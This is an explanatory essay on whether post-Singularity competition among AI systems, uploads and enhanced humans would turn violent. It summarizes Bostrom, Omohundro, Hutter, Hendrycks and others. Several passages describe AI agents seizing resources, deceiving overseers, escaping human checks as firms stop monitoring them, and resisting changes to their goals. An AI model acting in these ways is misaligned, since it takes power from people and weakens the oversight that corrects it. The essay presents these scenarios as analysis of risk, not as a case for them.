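# Competition Among Posthuman Agents After a Singularity, and Whether It Must Be Violent

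## What the scenario claims, and what counts as violence

A technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, advances so fast that it transforms society. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. In reply to commentators, he reduced his position to the conjectures that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that the progress following it would be qualitatively harder to understand than any before it.

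Neither conjecture settles how many such intelligences there would be or how they would treat one another. The scenario of posthuman competition assumes there would be many. In this literature, a posthuman agent is any goal-directed successor more capable than present humans: an artificial mind, an "upload" (a human mind run as software from a detailed brain scan), a radically enhanced human, or an organisation of these. Each has final goals, things it wants for their own sake, such as pleasure, knowledge or more copies of itself. Whatever its final goals, it will usually want matter, energy and space as means, because having more of them helps achieve most goals.

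Two papers supply most of the argument. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, asked whether competition among future minds might eliminate everything that people now value. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, examined the chance of an "evolutionary future", one that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Neither author predicts that outcome, though both think it hard to rule out. With the step to violence added, the argument runs like this:

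1. After a Singularity there are many independent posthuman agents, and their final goals differ.
2. Most of them seek matter, energy and space, because these serve almost any goal.
3. They differ in how fast they turn resources into further growth, and the differences last, because an agent can keep its design or copy it.
4. So the fastest growers come to hold most of what anyone holds.
5. The resources within reach are finite, so sooner or later an agent can grow only by acquiring what another already has.
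6. At that point some agents find it cheaper to seize than to buy, to make or to go without.
7. So the competition turns violent.

Much of the argument can hold even if a late step fails. If agents never gain by seizing resources from others, the fastest growers may still end up with nearly everything without having fought anyone. "Growth of the fittest" is a convenient name for this selection through unequal growth, in which the fastest growers gain share whether or not anyone else shrinks or dies.

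### Unequal growth as a form of selection

Natural selection requires that the members of a population vary, that they pass their traits on to their offspring, and that those traits affect how well they survive and reproduce. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the best-known version of these conditions in 1970. Because the conditions don't mention genes, others have tried to apply them well outside ordinary biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry lists attempts involving cultural ideas, the immune system and quantum mechanics.

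Selection can occur without anyone being killed, or even leaving fewer offspring. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) describes a population of two types that reproduce by splitting in two. Type A splits every day and type B every second day, because A has the more efficient metabolism. After ten days, one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32. No individual died without dividing, and each left exactly two offspring, yet type B has gone from half of the population to 3%. Godfrey-Smith regards this as clearly a case of natural selection, and it is a problem for textbook definitions that count offspring but ignore how quickly they are produced. Matthen and Ariew (2002) similarly describe the common-sense idea of selection as the "differential growth of gene frequencies" that results when advantageous traits spread faster than others.

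A posthuman agent might have no offspring. An artificial mind, for example, could keep adding computers to itself for a thousand years. The quaking aspen grows in a similar way. It often sends up new trunks from its own roots instead of producing seeds, and a single aspen can cover more than 100 acres. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of growth is selection in the full sense. Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, argues that a minimal form of selection needs only variation related to fitness and "memory", meaning that the population as a whole carries its mix of traits forward, with or without parents. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the importance of lineage-forming reproduction in evolution by natural selection*, reply that none of the proposed biological cases shows the full process running without lines of descent. The biologist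 Ford Doolittle has a still weaker notion of selection, which requires only differences in survival among potentially immortal entities. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* is sympathetic to this notion but quotes Godfrey-Smith's verdict that selection without reproduction is "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process".

The dispute affects how much the scenario can explain. Differences in growth rate can sort existing agents without any births, as long as the differences last. It is harder to explain how ever faster growers come to exist, because that requires new variants. Among posthuman agents, these could come from copying with changes or from deliberate redesign. Redesign would still fit Darwin's theory on Godfrey-Smith's account, because selection can act on variation produced for a purpose, although selection then explains less of the result.

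The replicator equation expresses the sorting in one line. In words: a type's share of the total changes at a rate equal to its present share multiplied by the gap between its own growth rate and the average growth rate. In symbols:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share that type i holds, fᵢ is its growth rate, and f̄ is the average of all the growth rates, weighted by share. A type that grows more slowly than the average loses share, even if it grows quickly. The average also rises as faster-growing types gain share, so a growth rate that once kept a type's share steady may later be too low to do so.

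Suppose two agents start with equal holdings and grow continuously, one at 5% a year and the other at 4%. At first, their combined holdings grow at 4.5% a year, and the slower agent's share of the total falls at a rate of a quarter of a percentage point a year.

| Years elapsed | Slower agent has grown | Faster agent has grown | Slower agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 50% |
| 100 | 55-fold | 148-fold | 27% |
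| 230 | 9,900-fold | 99,000-fold | 9% |
| 460 | 98 million-fold | 9.7 billion-fold | 1% |

After 460 years the slower agent holds about 1% of the total, although it is about 98 million times as large as when it began and nobody has harmed it. The ratio between the two agents is e^(0.01t), so the time this takes depends only on the gap between their growth rates. Faster growth can shorten that time. Bostrom suggests that a population of uploads, which could copy themselves almost instantly, might double in days. If one group doubled every 10 days and another every 12.5, the slower group's share would fall to 1% in eleven months.

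The growth rates in the example are fixed, but real rates may depend on which other agents are present. If each type grows faster when it is rare, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection, the two can settle into a stable mixture. The fastest grower takes nearly everything only if it keeps its advantage as it becomes more common.

### When the room runs out

Growth at a steady percentage cannot last in a finite region, and expanding outward postpones the end by less than one might expect. Vinge agreed that his Singularity did not imply that anything would become infinite. Bostrom points out that even a civilisation spreading in all directions at the speed of light would add resources only polynomially, while an unchecked population grows exponentially. The volume of a sphere expanding at light speed grows with the cube of time, so its yearly percentage growth is 3 divided by its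 age in years. That rate is 5% after 60 years, 4% after 75, and well under 1% after 460. Agents can keep up their old growth rates by filling space they have already reached, but only for a while. They might also draw more value from the same matter, but Assadi argues that this growth must stop too if there is any limit to the wealth that a fixed stock of resources can yield.

A limit on growth can protect the slower-growing agent. Suppose the two agents in the example share a region with room for their combined holdings to grow only a thousandfold. They fill it after about 148 years, when the slower agent still has 19% of the total. If both then keep what they have, their shares stay fixed, because there is no room left for unequal growth to change them.

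Biologists usually expect the opposite. Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, argued that when two species live in the same place in the same way, and one multiplies even slightly faster, the other must eventually disappear. He illustrated this with a savings bank that has two depositors and pays one 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank confiscates one million, taking from each in proportion to his balance. The depositor earning 2.01% eventually has everything, though if they started with equal balances, the ratio would take nearly 47,000 years to reach 99 to 1.

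The confiscations in Hardin's bank take the same proportion of every account, so only the interest changes the shares. The confiscations stop the total from growing, so an account with a falling share also has a falling balance. Death has the same effect in nature. When organisms die, the faster breeders fill more than their share of the vacant places. Posthuman agents might have no equivalent. Uploads would not age, as Bostrom notes, and backup copies in scattered places would protect them against accidents. A faster grower would have no vacancy to fill unless an existing owner died, decayed or sold.

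While there is unclaimed matter nearby, an agent that wants more can usually get it without conflict. Once everything has an owner, the agent must make better use of what it has, buy from others, take from them, or stop growing. It has lost what is often the easiest alternative to force. Agents may also use force before they reach this limit, since people rob one another even in growing economies, and an agent with foresight might attack long before unclaimed matter runs out.

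Assadi's historical example follows this course. Farming yielded more food from a given area than foraging did, so farming societies supported larger populations. For a time the two groups could grow side by side at different rates. As the farmers multiplied, they came to fight the foragers over land and tended to win because there were more of them. Foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than foragers, and Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen the change if given the choice. The example shows that unequal growth can lead to fighting, but these bands had no common authority and little means of enforcing agreements with each other, and posthuman agents might have both a common authority and a way to enforce agreements.

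### Being outcompeted and being attacked

Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which one kind of agent can outcompete another. In the first, the winners gradually acquire the losers' resources until the losers run out and go extinct. This is the usual result in ecology. In the second, the losers survive indefinitely, perhaps with no fall in their numbers, but their share of the population and of the world's wealth steadily declines. The slower agent in the worked example loses only in this second sense.

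Bostrom is concerned with what he calls eudaemonic agents, conscious beings that pursue friendship, art, play and the like for their own sake, and their competition with agents that have given these up for efficiency. He doubts that eudaemonic agents could, in the long run, stop their competitors from engulfing them and taking their property. Even if they could, he would call the outcome a disaster, because the competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that might have served better purposes. He allows that strict enforcement of property rights might confine the loss to resources that the eudaemonic agents never owned. This second objection is about waste, so one can accept it without expecting violence.

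For the question of violence a finer division is more useful. An agent can lose ground to its competitors in four ways.

It can be outgrown. Its neighbours become larger, and it keeps everything it had.

An agent can be outbid when richer agents offer more for something it wants or needs. An agent that owns its power supply may benefit, since it can sell at a high price or decline to sell, but one that rents can be priced out. Bostrom argues that if uploads copied themselves freely, their numbers would grow faster than the economy and drive average income down towards the point at which few could afford to reproduce. An upload that lived on rented computers might become unable to pay for them and stop running.

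An agent can also lose by coercion, handing over what it has because a stronger agent threatens to destroy it if it refuses. Finally, a competitor can attack the agent and destroy it or seize its holdings.

In this scenario, violence means destroying or seizing an agent, or what it holds, by force and against its will. This includes attack but not being outgrown or outbid. Coercion is harder to classify, because a successful threat destroys nothing and the transfer looks peaceful, but the victim gives in only because the demand is backed by force. Some of what Bostrom classes as robbery is coercion of this kind, such as powerful agents getting governments to pass laws that unfairly favour them, since such laws work because somebody enforces them. So a forecast that posthuman agents will settle without fighting is weaker than a forecast that nobody will lose anything through force, since the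 first could come true even if the weak paid tribute for ever.

Violence also differs from harm. The upload that cannot pay its rent is gone, though no one used force against it, while the agent that pays tribute survives. Violence differs from waste too. Two agents that each spend half their energy guarding against the other, and never exchange a shot, are in negative-sum competition, meaning that both end up worse off than under some agreement that was open to them. An agent that reaches an empty star system first takes nothing that anyone holds, even if it shuts out every later arrival, so by this definition a race for unclaimed space is peaceful until someone contests a claim.

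Competition in nature can be violent or peaceful. In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) first describes Darwinian competition as a contest in copying. When space and energy are scarce, organisms that are better at taking what they need to copy themselves become more common. He treats predation and parasitism as further developments, and observes that not every organism can live by them because prey and hosts are limited. The same constraint applies to posthuman agents, since someone has to produce or gather the resources that others seize, and seizing them usually destroys some. Fast growth alone is therefore no reason to expect the fastest growers to be raiders, which depends on what agents lose and gain by raiding.

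### What the scenario assumes

The full scenario, violence included, rests on seven assumptions:

- **Many agents:** no single power controls the rest from the start.
- **Differing goals:** the agents do not all want the same final outcome.
- **Scarcity:** there is less matter, energy and space than the agents together would use.
- **Heritable differences in growth:** some agents grow faster, and they or their copies stay faster.
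- **Unsatisfied goals:** some agents always have a use for more resources.
- **No effective restraint:** neither law, nor agreement, nor a singleton (a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level) holds the fast growers back.
- **Seizing pays:** for some agents, at some point, taking by force brings in more than trading or making.

If we drop the assumption about seizing, the remaining assumptions still allow very unequal shares, and possibly the extinction of agents who cannot support themselves, but they give no reason to expect war.

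## The case that natural selection would continue

In August 1997, members of Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped to overcome the limits of human biology through technology, discussed where a mind that filled a whole galaxy could keep its backup. Geoff Smith thought such a mind would also have rivals to worry about. In messages that Dan Clemmensen (1997) and Darren Reynolds (1997) quoted, he remarked that the great European forest had once seemed as plentiful as galaxies do now. He expected minds that kept backups to lose to minds twice as massive that kept none. He asked whether it was paranoid to think that "the universe will only become more Darwinian after the singularity".

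The futurist Anders Sandberg (1997) argued that whether competition turned violent would depend on which behavior was advantageous. Evolution gets nastier as resources get scarcer, he wrote, but species compete only when they share a niche, or way of getting resources. Otherwise they ignore or depend on one another. He expected many niches after a Singularity. Even if a few kinds of tiny machines turned all matter into computers, varied communities of software minds could develop inside those computers. Their designers might also arrange for resources to grow faster than anyone used them, as the uploads do in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*.

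Neither specialization nor expansion would fully eliminate competition. Two software minds might do such different work that they never meet, but both need processors and electricity, so they share a niche at that level. Unchecked copying would outpace even expansion at light speed, so resources can stay ahead of demand only if something limits the number of minds or how fast they run.

A September 2000 thread, "Why would AI want to be friendly?", reached the same difficulty by a different argument. Eugene Leitl (2000) held that Darwinian evolution needs only imperfect replication and limited resources, whatever the replicators are made of. Samantha Atkins (2000) replied that artificial minds could copy themselves as perfectly as they liked. But she conceded that the computers themselves would be worth competing for, because software can copy itself much faster than materials can be mined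 and new hardware built. Leitl had argued the day before that this difference in speed would create instant scarcity.

Atkins's point about perfect copying still matters, because with perfect copying new variants would arise only through deliberate redesign, not by accident. Sandberg had suggested that posthuman minds might evolve more like memes than like organisms. Memes are ideas and habits that people pass on to one another and often deliberately alter.

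Leitl did not think there had to be many AIs at the start. He thought the first self-improving AI would wipe out its competitors and only then diversify into all sorts of creatures, some of them very stupid. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Damien Broderick (2000), objected that a superintelligence would need an explicit drive to reproduce and diversify at the expense of its own welfare. He returned to the subject in a 2004 exchange with Perry Metzger. Leitl's version fails if the winner keeps control over the design of its copies, because it then has no reason to create rivals.

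Members also disagreed about cooperation. Hal Finney (1997) offered ants as a counterexample to predictions of a more Darwinian future, because they cooperate, thrive and have changed little in millions of years. But selection can preserve a successful design by weeding out variants, and ants that cooperate within a colony often fight other colonies. Atkins wondered whether cooperation was ever more than a local strategy of this kind. Leitl accepted that cooperation would emerge among agents that interacted repeatedly, could recognise each other and benefited from interacting. He did not think that humans trying to contain a fast-spreading AI would meet those conditions.

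### Why agents need not have evolved in order to compete

Animals seek food and territory because ancestors that did so left more descendants. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an artificial mind would acquire similar ambitions even without such ancestors. He began from the fact that doing anything takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), so having more of them helps with almost any goal.

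He then argued that a mind able to redesign itself would pursue resources more consistently than an evolved one. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley could drive in circles indefinitely, burning fuel and gaining nothing. A self-improving system has a reason to find and remove such flaws, and Omohundro's theorem states that a system with none of them acts as a rational economic agent, always choosing the action with the highest expected value by its own standards. Evolution is less thorough, because it removes only the flaws that have proved harmful in situations that arose. Omohundro described a bird whose ancestors had never encountered a shiny car bumper. It mistook its reflection in one for a rival and attacked it every day for a month.

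Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called the resulting tendencies "drives" and claimed that they would appear in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless explicitly counteracted. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It would still want computers to think with and money for books and tutors, and it would want to reach new resources, including those in space, before anyone else. Where others already hold the resources, Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get them. The argument explains why the robot would want what others have, but its choice of method depends on the disadvantages of each.

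The argument could fail if agents have goals that modest resources can satisfy. Omohundro accepts that designers could build limits on resource use into a system's goals, though he expects the system to face continuing pressure to get around them. Even if such limits work, nearly every agent must have them, because one insatiable agent among a thousand contented ones will in time own most of the world unless the others restrain it.

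The argument would also fail if advanced AI systems had no goals of their own. Eric Drexler argues in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) that our intuitions about intelligence come from biologically evolved minds, and that AI differs from those minds in ways that should change our default expectations. If he is right, the systems themselves would not compete, but the people and organisations using them still might.

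### What selection would favour

Omohundro considered one agent at a time, while another computer scientist, Marcus Hutter, considered a whole society of them. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a virtual world, similar to the online world Second Life, whose inhabitants are uploads or artificial minds intelligent enough to build more intelligent successors. At first they have varied goals, and they cooperate and compete much as people do. But those who aim to acquire computing power get more of it than those who don't, so they spread and the others perish. Soon most of the inhabitants are agents whose goal is to compete for resources, and they use up whatever computing power is available.

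Hutter expects these agents to limit their hostility only where that serves their interests. He thinks they could still show a good deal of restraint. His example is modern weapons, which have made most wars a loss for both sides and so helped economic competition replace war. He describes the agents' world as neither heaven nor hell, since the winners would enjoy the contest and the losers would hate it.

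He also expects competition to raise intelligence, which he defines as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On a formal measure of this ability, a theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. AIXI can't be built because it would need infinite computing power, but Hutter argues that competing agents would come as close to it as their hardware allowed. Among the most intelligent agents, a tiny advantage might decide who survives. He compares this to races won by a split second, but admits that the analogy is weak.

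Selection favours intelligence only if intelligence brings in resources and those resources turn into growth. Hutter's own examples show that this can fail to happen. Bacteria spread very successfully without being intelligent, and he notes that among present-day humans, intelligence goes with power and economic success but with fewer children. Uploads could turn resources into growth by spending what they earn on copies of themselves, but only if they wanted to.

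Hutter's argument is also in some tension with Omohundro's. If agents with almost any goal will seek computing power as a means, those that want it for its own sake have less of an advantage than Hutter suggests. They still have some advantage because they never have to stop investing, whereas an agent that wants computing power in order to compose music will at some point stop investing and compose. This advantage shrinks if the composer is willing to put off composing for a very long time.

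Hutter's prediction applies only to societies of numerous, free agents. A single government might keep the peace if it could quickly remove anyone who broke the rules, though he suspects that the inhabitants would lose their privacy and much of their freedom. A virtual world might also have only one inhabitant from the beginning.

### Copying and the fall to subsistence

In his 2004 paper, Bostrom asked what free copying would do to incomes. A human child takes about twenty years to raise and educate, but a copy of an upload starts as an adult with all the original's skills and costs only the hardware and electricity it runs on.

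Suppose most uploads make no copies, but one in a million copies itself whenever it can, and its line doubles every ten days. After 200 days, the copiers make up about half of the population. Each copy shares the original's willingness to copy, so the growth continues, and from then on the population expands about as fast as the hardware supply allows.

The rest of the economy has to build mines, power stations and factories, which takes longer. Average income falls whenever the population grows faster than output. According to Hutter, the economist Robin Hanson thought that an economy of superhuman machines might double every month, or possibly every week. If output doubles every 30 days and the population every 10, average income halves every 15 days. Uploads that start with a thousand times the income they need to survive would reach subsistence in about five months. Income stops falling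 at that point because most uploads can pay for their own running costs but not for another copy.

If the economy doubled every week instead, output would outpace a population that doubled every ten days, and average income would rise. The rise would not last, because uploads with spare hardware could copy themselves much faster than once every ten days, and no economy can keep doubling every week in a finite region. Average income could stay above subsistence in the long run only if every line of uploads limited its own copying or something else limited it.

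Individual uploads could also differ widely from the average. One that owned land or power stations, and did not divide them among its copies, could stay rich while wages collapsed. In *If Uploads Come First*, a 1994 essay that KurzweilAI republished in 2001, Hanson expected wages in such an economy to fall but total wealth to rise, so that everyone could gain by accepting uploads, or at worst by taxing them. He also expected cheap copying to make Darwinian evolution a powerful influence on human values again. Most uploads, he thought, would value life even when it was hard or short, since those that didn't would make fewer copies.

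Bostrom adds that agents who foresee being outcompeted may change their behaviour well before it happens. An upload that likes long holidays might expect to be priced out by copies that never take one, and edit its own mind to remove the preference. If every upload made the same forecast, the preference could disappear from the population within hours, without any deaths.

Omohundro's work suggests a reason to doubt this. He expects agents to guard their final goals closely, since an agent whose goals have changed will no longer work for what it now wants. A chess robot would resist being made to play checkers as well. But his few exceptions fit Bostrom's scenario quite well. He writes that a system that had become very poor might accept payment to alter its goals, and that a defeated one would rather keep some of its goals than none. He regards such situations as rare, but they might be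 common in an economy close to subsistence. Agents would not adapt early if they preferred dying out to changing, or if they used the same foresight to agree on limits before the pressure arrived.

### Why present abundance may mislead

Recent history seems to be evidence against continued selection. Incomes have risen for two centuries, and birth rates in rich countries have fallen. Assadi acknowledges that many societies keep practices that appear to put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear energy more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Constitutions and religions have also shaped events for centuries, though they were not obviously the most competitive ones available. Assadi nevertheless gives two reasons for thinking that this freedom from competitive pressure may be temporary.

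One reason is that people today live far above subsistence. If growth in wealth eventually reaches a limit, population growth could use up the surplus. The period since the industrial revolution would then have been a brief gap between two long eras of scarcity. People struggling to survive have less to spend on things they value for their own sake. This reason no longer holds if populations stay small by choice, as they have in rich countries so far, and the groups that choose otherwise never become large.

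His other reason is the speed of technological change. An institution well suited to one level of technology needs time to displace its rivals. Lately technology has moved on before that could happen, which is why people can accuse generals of preparing for the last war. If technology stops advancing, the institutions best suited to it will have as long as they need to displace the rest.

A Singularity is by definition a period of very fast change, so by this reasoning it should weaken selection, which would take hold only afterwards, once the best designs stopped changing. The outcome depends on whether technologies or agents are replaced faster. If agents can copy and replace one another in hours, a technology that lasts a year may last long enough for the agents that use it best to take over.

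The spread of farming is Assadi's main example of how such a process can end. After thousands of years of competition for territory, nearly everyone was farming, despite the harm to early farmers' health. The writer Jared Diamond called the adoption of agriculture the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it was not a mistake, because nobody chose it, and nobody could have chosen it with Stone Age technology.

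Andrew Bard Schmookler describes a more general version of this trap in *The Parable of the Tribes*. He argues that a society facing a more powerful neighbour can only withdraw, be destroyed, be transformed or imitate the neighbour, and that all four outcomes spread the neighbour's way of life. Withdrawal has saved some societies, but only in places that were hard to reach, such as dense jungles and deserts. The pattern would not apply to posthuman agents if they could defend themselves with few resources, or if they could make a collective choice, which Stone Age societies could not.

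### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, applied the argument to a much nearer future. His *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) became an influential statement of the view. Its premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning they pursue their own interests with little regard for humans.

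In Hendrycks's illustration, companies give AI agents different tasks and rules. One company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent may seldom break the law, but it has more options, so it does better overall. Other companies copy what works. As the agents prove reliable, their owners check them less often and trust them with budgets, hiring and strategy, because firms that insist on checking everything fall behind. Eventually AI systems design their own successors. Hendrycks points out that the number of generations is what matters in evolution, and that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime.

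At first, humans do the selecting by deciding which systems to buy and copy, and they might well reject one known to cheat. The first premise therefore holds only if competition is strong enough to override their preferences or they can't detect the cheating. It would also fail if one developer supplied nearly everyone. Hendrycks describes such a case, in which a single careful laboratory dominates the market and its intentions shape almost every advanced AI, but he considers it highly improbable. The second premise has exceptions in nature, such as ants, and critics have disputed whether it applies to AI at all.

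Markets might also provide a check. *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, an essay on the website Edge, predicts that intelligent machines will compete "in Darwinian fashion", but mostly as corporations do, by selling goods and services. It expects the first such machines to be expensive to run, so they will have to bring in enough money to cover that expense. The essay presents machines controlled by governments as a greater concern, since governments make their own laws and can compete through warfare.

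In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the economist Balázs Szentes studies the market case formally. He calls a market equilibrium evolutionarily stable if, whenever the software of a few machines changes slightly, market forces keep the altered machines from spreading. His benchmark is a perfectly transparent economy, in which prices lead even badly misaligned machines to use resources efficiently, as standard economic theory shows they can for selfish humans. Perfect transparency rules out deception, however, and Hendrycks expects successful AI agents to be deceptive. Because the benchmark assumes honest information, it doesn't show that competing machines would provide it.

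In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) list "new competitive pressures" among the grand challenges that advanced AI would bring, as a separate item from AI takeover. They estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans, and expect this to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Human deliberation would not speed up to match. For the people in charge, it would be like living through a century of normal progress while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Laws and agreements that might hold back the fastest growers would therefore be hardest to make when growth was fastest. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI advisers could help a good deal, but that decisions would still have to wait for human brains and institutional timetables. Institutions could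 keep up only if people handed more of the decisions to AI, which is how people lose control in Hendrycks's story.

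## The case that selection would weaken or stop

In January 2004, subscribers to SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity, argued over whether natural selection would continue after it. Perry Metzger compared getting rid of selection to getting rid of gravity. He wrote that there would be selection pressure wherever resources were limited and several competitors could pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky replied that selection has a noticeable effect only where seven conditions all hold, which he listed. Metzger agreed that resources had to be limited, but thought the other six conditions were either unnecessary or easy to meet.

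| Yudkowsky's condition | Metzger's reply |
|---|---|
| Limited resources | Agreed |
| Frequent death, which frees resources | Many single-celled organisms have no fixed lifespan and still evolve. Besides, ill-prepared agents will go on dying when they meet better-prepared ones |
| Competing types with heritable characteristics | Any change at all creates different types |
| Substantial variation in those characteristics | A little is enough to begin with, and more will arise, if only because agents have different experiences |
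| Substantial differences in reproductive success | Slight advantages add up over time, like compound interest |
| A correlation between heritable characteristics and success | Crucial for DNA, but less so once agents design their own descendants |
| Many generations | Breeders have transformed animals in six to twelve |

Metzger's single-celled organisms are a poor example. Bacteria may not age, but hunger, viruses and predators kill them in huge numbers. Godfrey-Smith's two dividing types are a better example, since the faster-dividing type took over without any deaths. So selection doesn't need death while there is room to grow. Once the room runs out, shares stay fixed unless holdings change hands, so Yudkowsky's condition matters a great deal.

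Metzger expected violence to cause the deaths that drive selection, but this assumes that agents would be violent, which is the point in question. Anyone who expects long-lived agents to leave one another alone therefore has some reason to expect selection to weaken.

### How much a small advantage can do

Differences in growth rate take time to compound, and a finite world may not allow enough of it. If one type's growth rate is a fraction *s* below another's, the ratio between them changes by a factor of 2^(ns) by the time the faster type has doubled *n* times. A self-copying machine the size of a bacterium would need about 132 doublings to equal the mass of the Earth. If two such machines started together and one line grew 5% more slowly, the faster line would end up with about 99% of the planet.

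A much smaller advantage would make almost no difference. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), his fuller answer to Metzger, Yudkowsky imagined a tiny machine that copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and a lucky assembly error that cuts this to 999.99999 seconds. The machines would use up the Earth in about a day and a half. By then, the improved line would be less than one part in a million larger than without the error.

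Agents that begin with whole planets have fewer doublings left. Going from the mass of the Earth to all the ordinary matter in the Milky Way takes about 54 doublings, so a 99-to-1 result would require a gap of about 12% in growth rates. Better use of the same matter would add some doublings, but Metzger's reply still works only when the differences between agents are sizeable.

His reply about correlation is the least successful of the six. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay explains why with an equation named after the geneticist George Price, which in its simplest form reads:

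Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)

Here z is some characteristic, Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next, and w is relative fitness, an individual's reproductive success divided by the average. The covariance measures how far z and w vary together. If successful agents have, on average, the same amount of the characteristic as unsuccessful ones, the covariance is zero and selection doesn't change the average, however fierce the competition. An agent that spends a fortune saving everyone from a disaster gains no relative fitness, since its rivals benefit as much as it does. Designers can change their descendants without any such correlation, but then design causes the change rather than selection. Metzger could have said that designers will study their most successful rivals and imitate them, which would have much the same effect as selection without births or deaths.

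He was right that a few generations can be enough. His evidence was a set of Russian experiments in domesticating wild animals, but in such experiments people decide which animals breed. Without a breeder, the process is usually much slower. Yudkowsky calculates that a gene giving a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread, and evolution can't build on it with another gene that depends on it until then. He doubts that corporations evolve in this sense. Bankruptcy removes incompetent ones, but a company's character depends heavily on its senior people, who can't be copied into a new subsidiary. The complicated parts of a successful company come from human planning, and selection by bankruptcy adds only a little information.

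The essay's conclusion is about complex adaptations, which evolution builds through many small steps. A commenter pointed out that selection can have dramatic results without building anything. If a mutation removed the off switch from one machine in a self-copying population, its descendants could cover the planet after a single step of selection. An initially rare type of space colonist could also come to dominate the frontier without becoming any more complex. Yudkowsky is more convincing that blind selection would not design posthuman agents, but Metzger is more convincing that unequal growth would change which existing agents predominate.

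### Copying without errors

Advanced agents could probably prevent accidental variation. When cells copy DNA, the raw error rate is about one letter in 100,000, according to Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine*, and proofreading and repair reduce it at least a hundredfold. Computers can copy far more accurately. A digital mind is a file, and a machine that copies it can compute a short "fingerprint" from the copy's contents and compare it with the original's. If the two differ, the machine deletes the copy and tries again. With a 256-bit fingerprint, a randomly damaged copy has about one chance in 10^77 of passing this check.

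Yudkowsky's essay endorses a further safeguard suggested by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. Designers would encrypt a machine's instructions so that changing one bit scrambles all of them. A damaged copy then doesn't work at all, whereas a damaged organism may work slightly differently and pass the difference on. One commenter noted that encryption has an advantage over fingerprints, because a machine with a broken checking routine may go on to build mutants, but one with a broken decryption routine can't read its own instructions. Another doubted that designers would accept the handicap, since decryption takes effort and a machine that never varies cannot adapt to new parasites.

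Errors might also arise inside a mind as it runs. In late 1998, Leitl warned that in a large enough civilisation of identical minds, some part of some copy would eventually go wrong and the fault would spread rapidly. Yudkowsky answered that the complexity of attack that chance can produce grows only with the logarithm of computing power. Each additional bit that must be right by luck doubles the number of tries needed, so a thousand times more computing power adds only about ten bits. Defences would need to improve only at the same slow rate. This answers the worry about accidents, but Yudkowsky was assuming that nobody would attack deliberately.

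Perfect copying also makes existing differences last, which favours selection. Yudkowsky's own list of requirements in 2007 includes characteristics that descendants inherit faithfully over many generations. Bostrom raised a related objection in his 2004 paper, that the starting population of posthuman agents would already vary, so selection would have something to act on even if no copy ever contained an error. New traits could also come from learning, deliberate enhancement, and combining mental modules in new ways.

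Sorting would stop once it used up the starting variety, unless new variety replaced it. Bostrom's other sources of variety could do this, but unlike with mutation, an agent can often decide which changes to accept. Omohundro's agents protect their final goals, so they would accept a better memory but refuse new final goals. The difficulty is making such improvements without risking a change to those goals.

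Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how a group of uploads could keep its members loyal. The group saves the state of one member and examines it thoroughly, with psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of its software. If its loyalties are sound, the group makes as many copies as it needs. Each copy works for a short time, and then the group deletes it and starts a fresh one from the same saved state, so that no copy lives long enough for experience to change its values. The copies must be willing to be deleted for the sake of the group, which Shulman calls a superorganism. When a job requires longer study, the group can save a new state afterward, but it would presumably have to test the mind again, because learning may have changed it in other ways too.

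Shulman does not think this would be enough to stop selection. In an unregulated market, he expects superorganisms to outbid uploads that care about their individual survival, which would itself be selection on a large scale. And when wages are close to subsistence, agents may be too poor to preserve their goals even if they know exactly how. If altering the software raises output but also raises the risk of insanity or changed values, groups that refuse the alteration could lose their livelihoods to groups that accept it.

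### Selection with a breeder

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich wrote their paper in reply to Hendrycks's argument that competition will make AI systems selfish. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. But dogs meet them too, and people have bred most dogs to be friendly. An aggressive dog is likely to die young or leave no puppies. Lewontin's conditions can be met whether selection is blind or deliberate, and Boudry and Friederich argue that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness. In their view, Hendrycks shows that AI systems will evolve, but his conclusion that they will become selfish follows only if the selection is blind.

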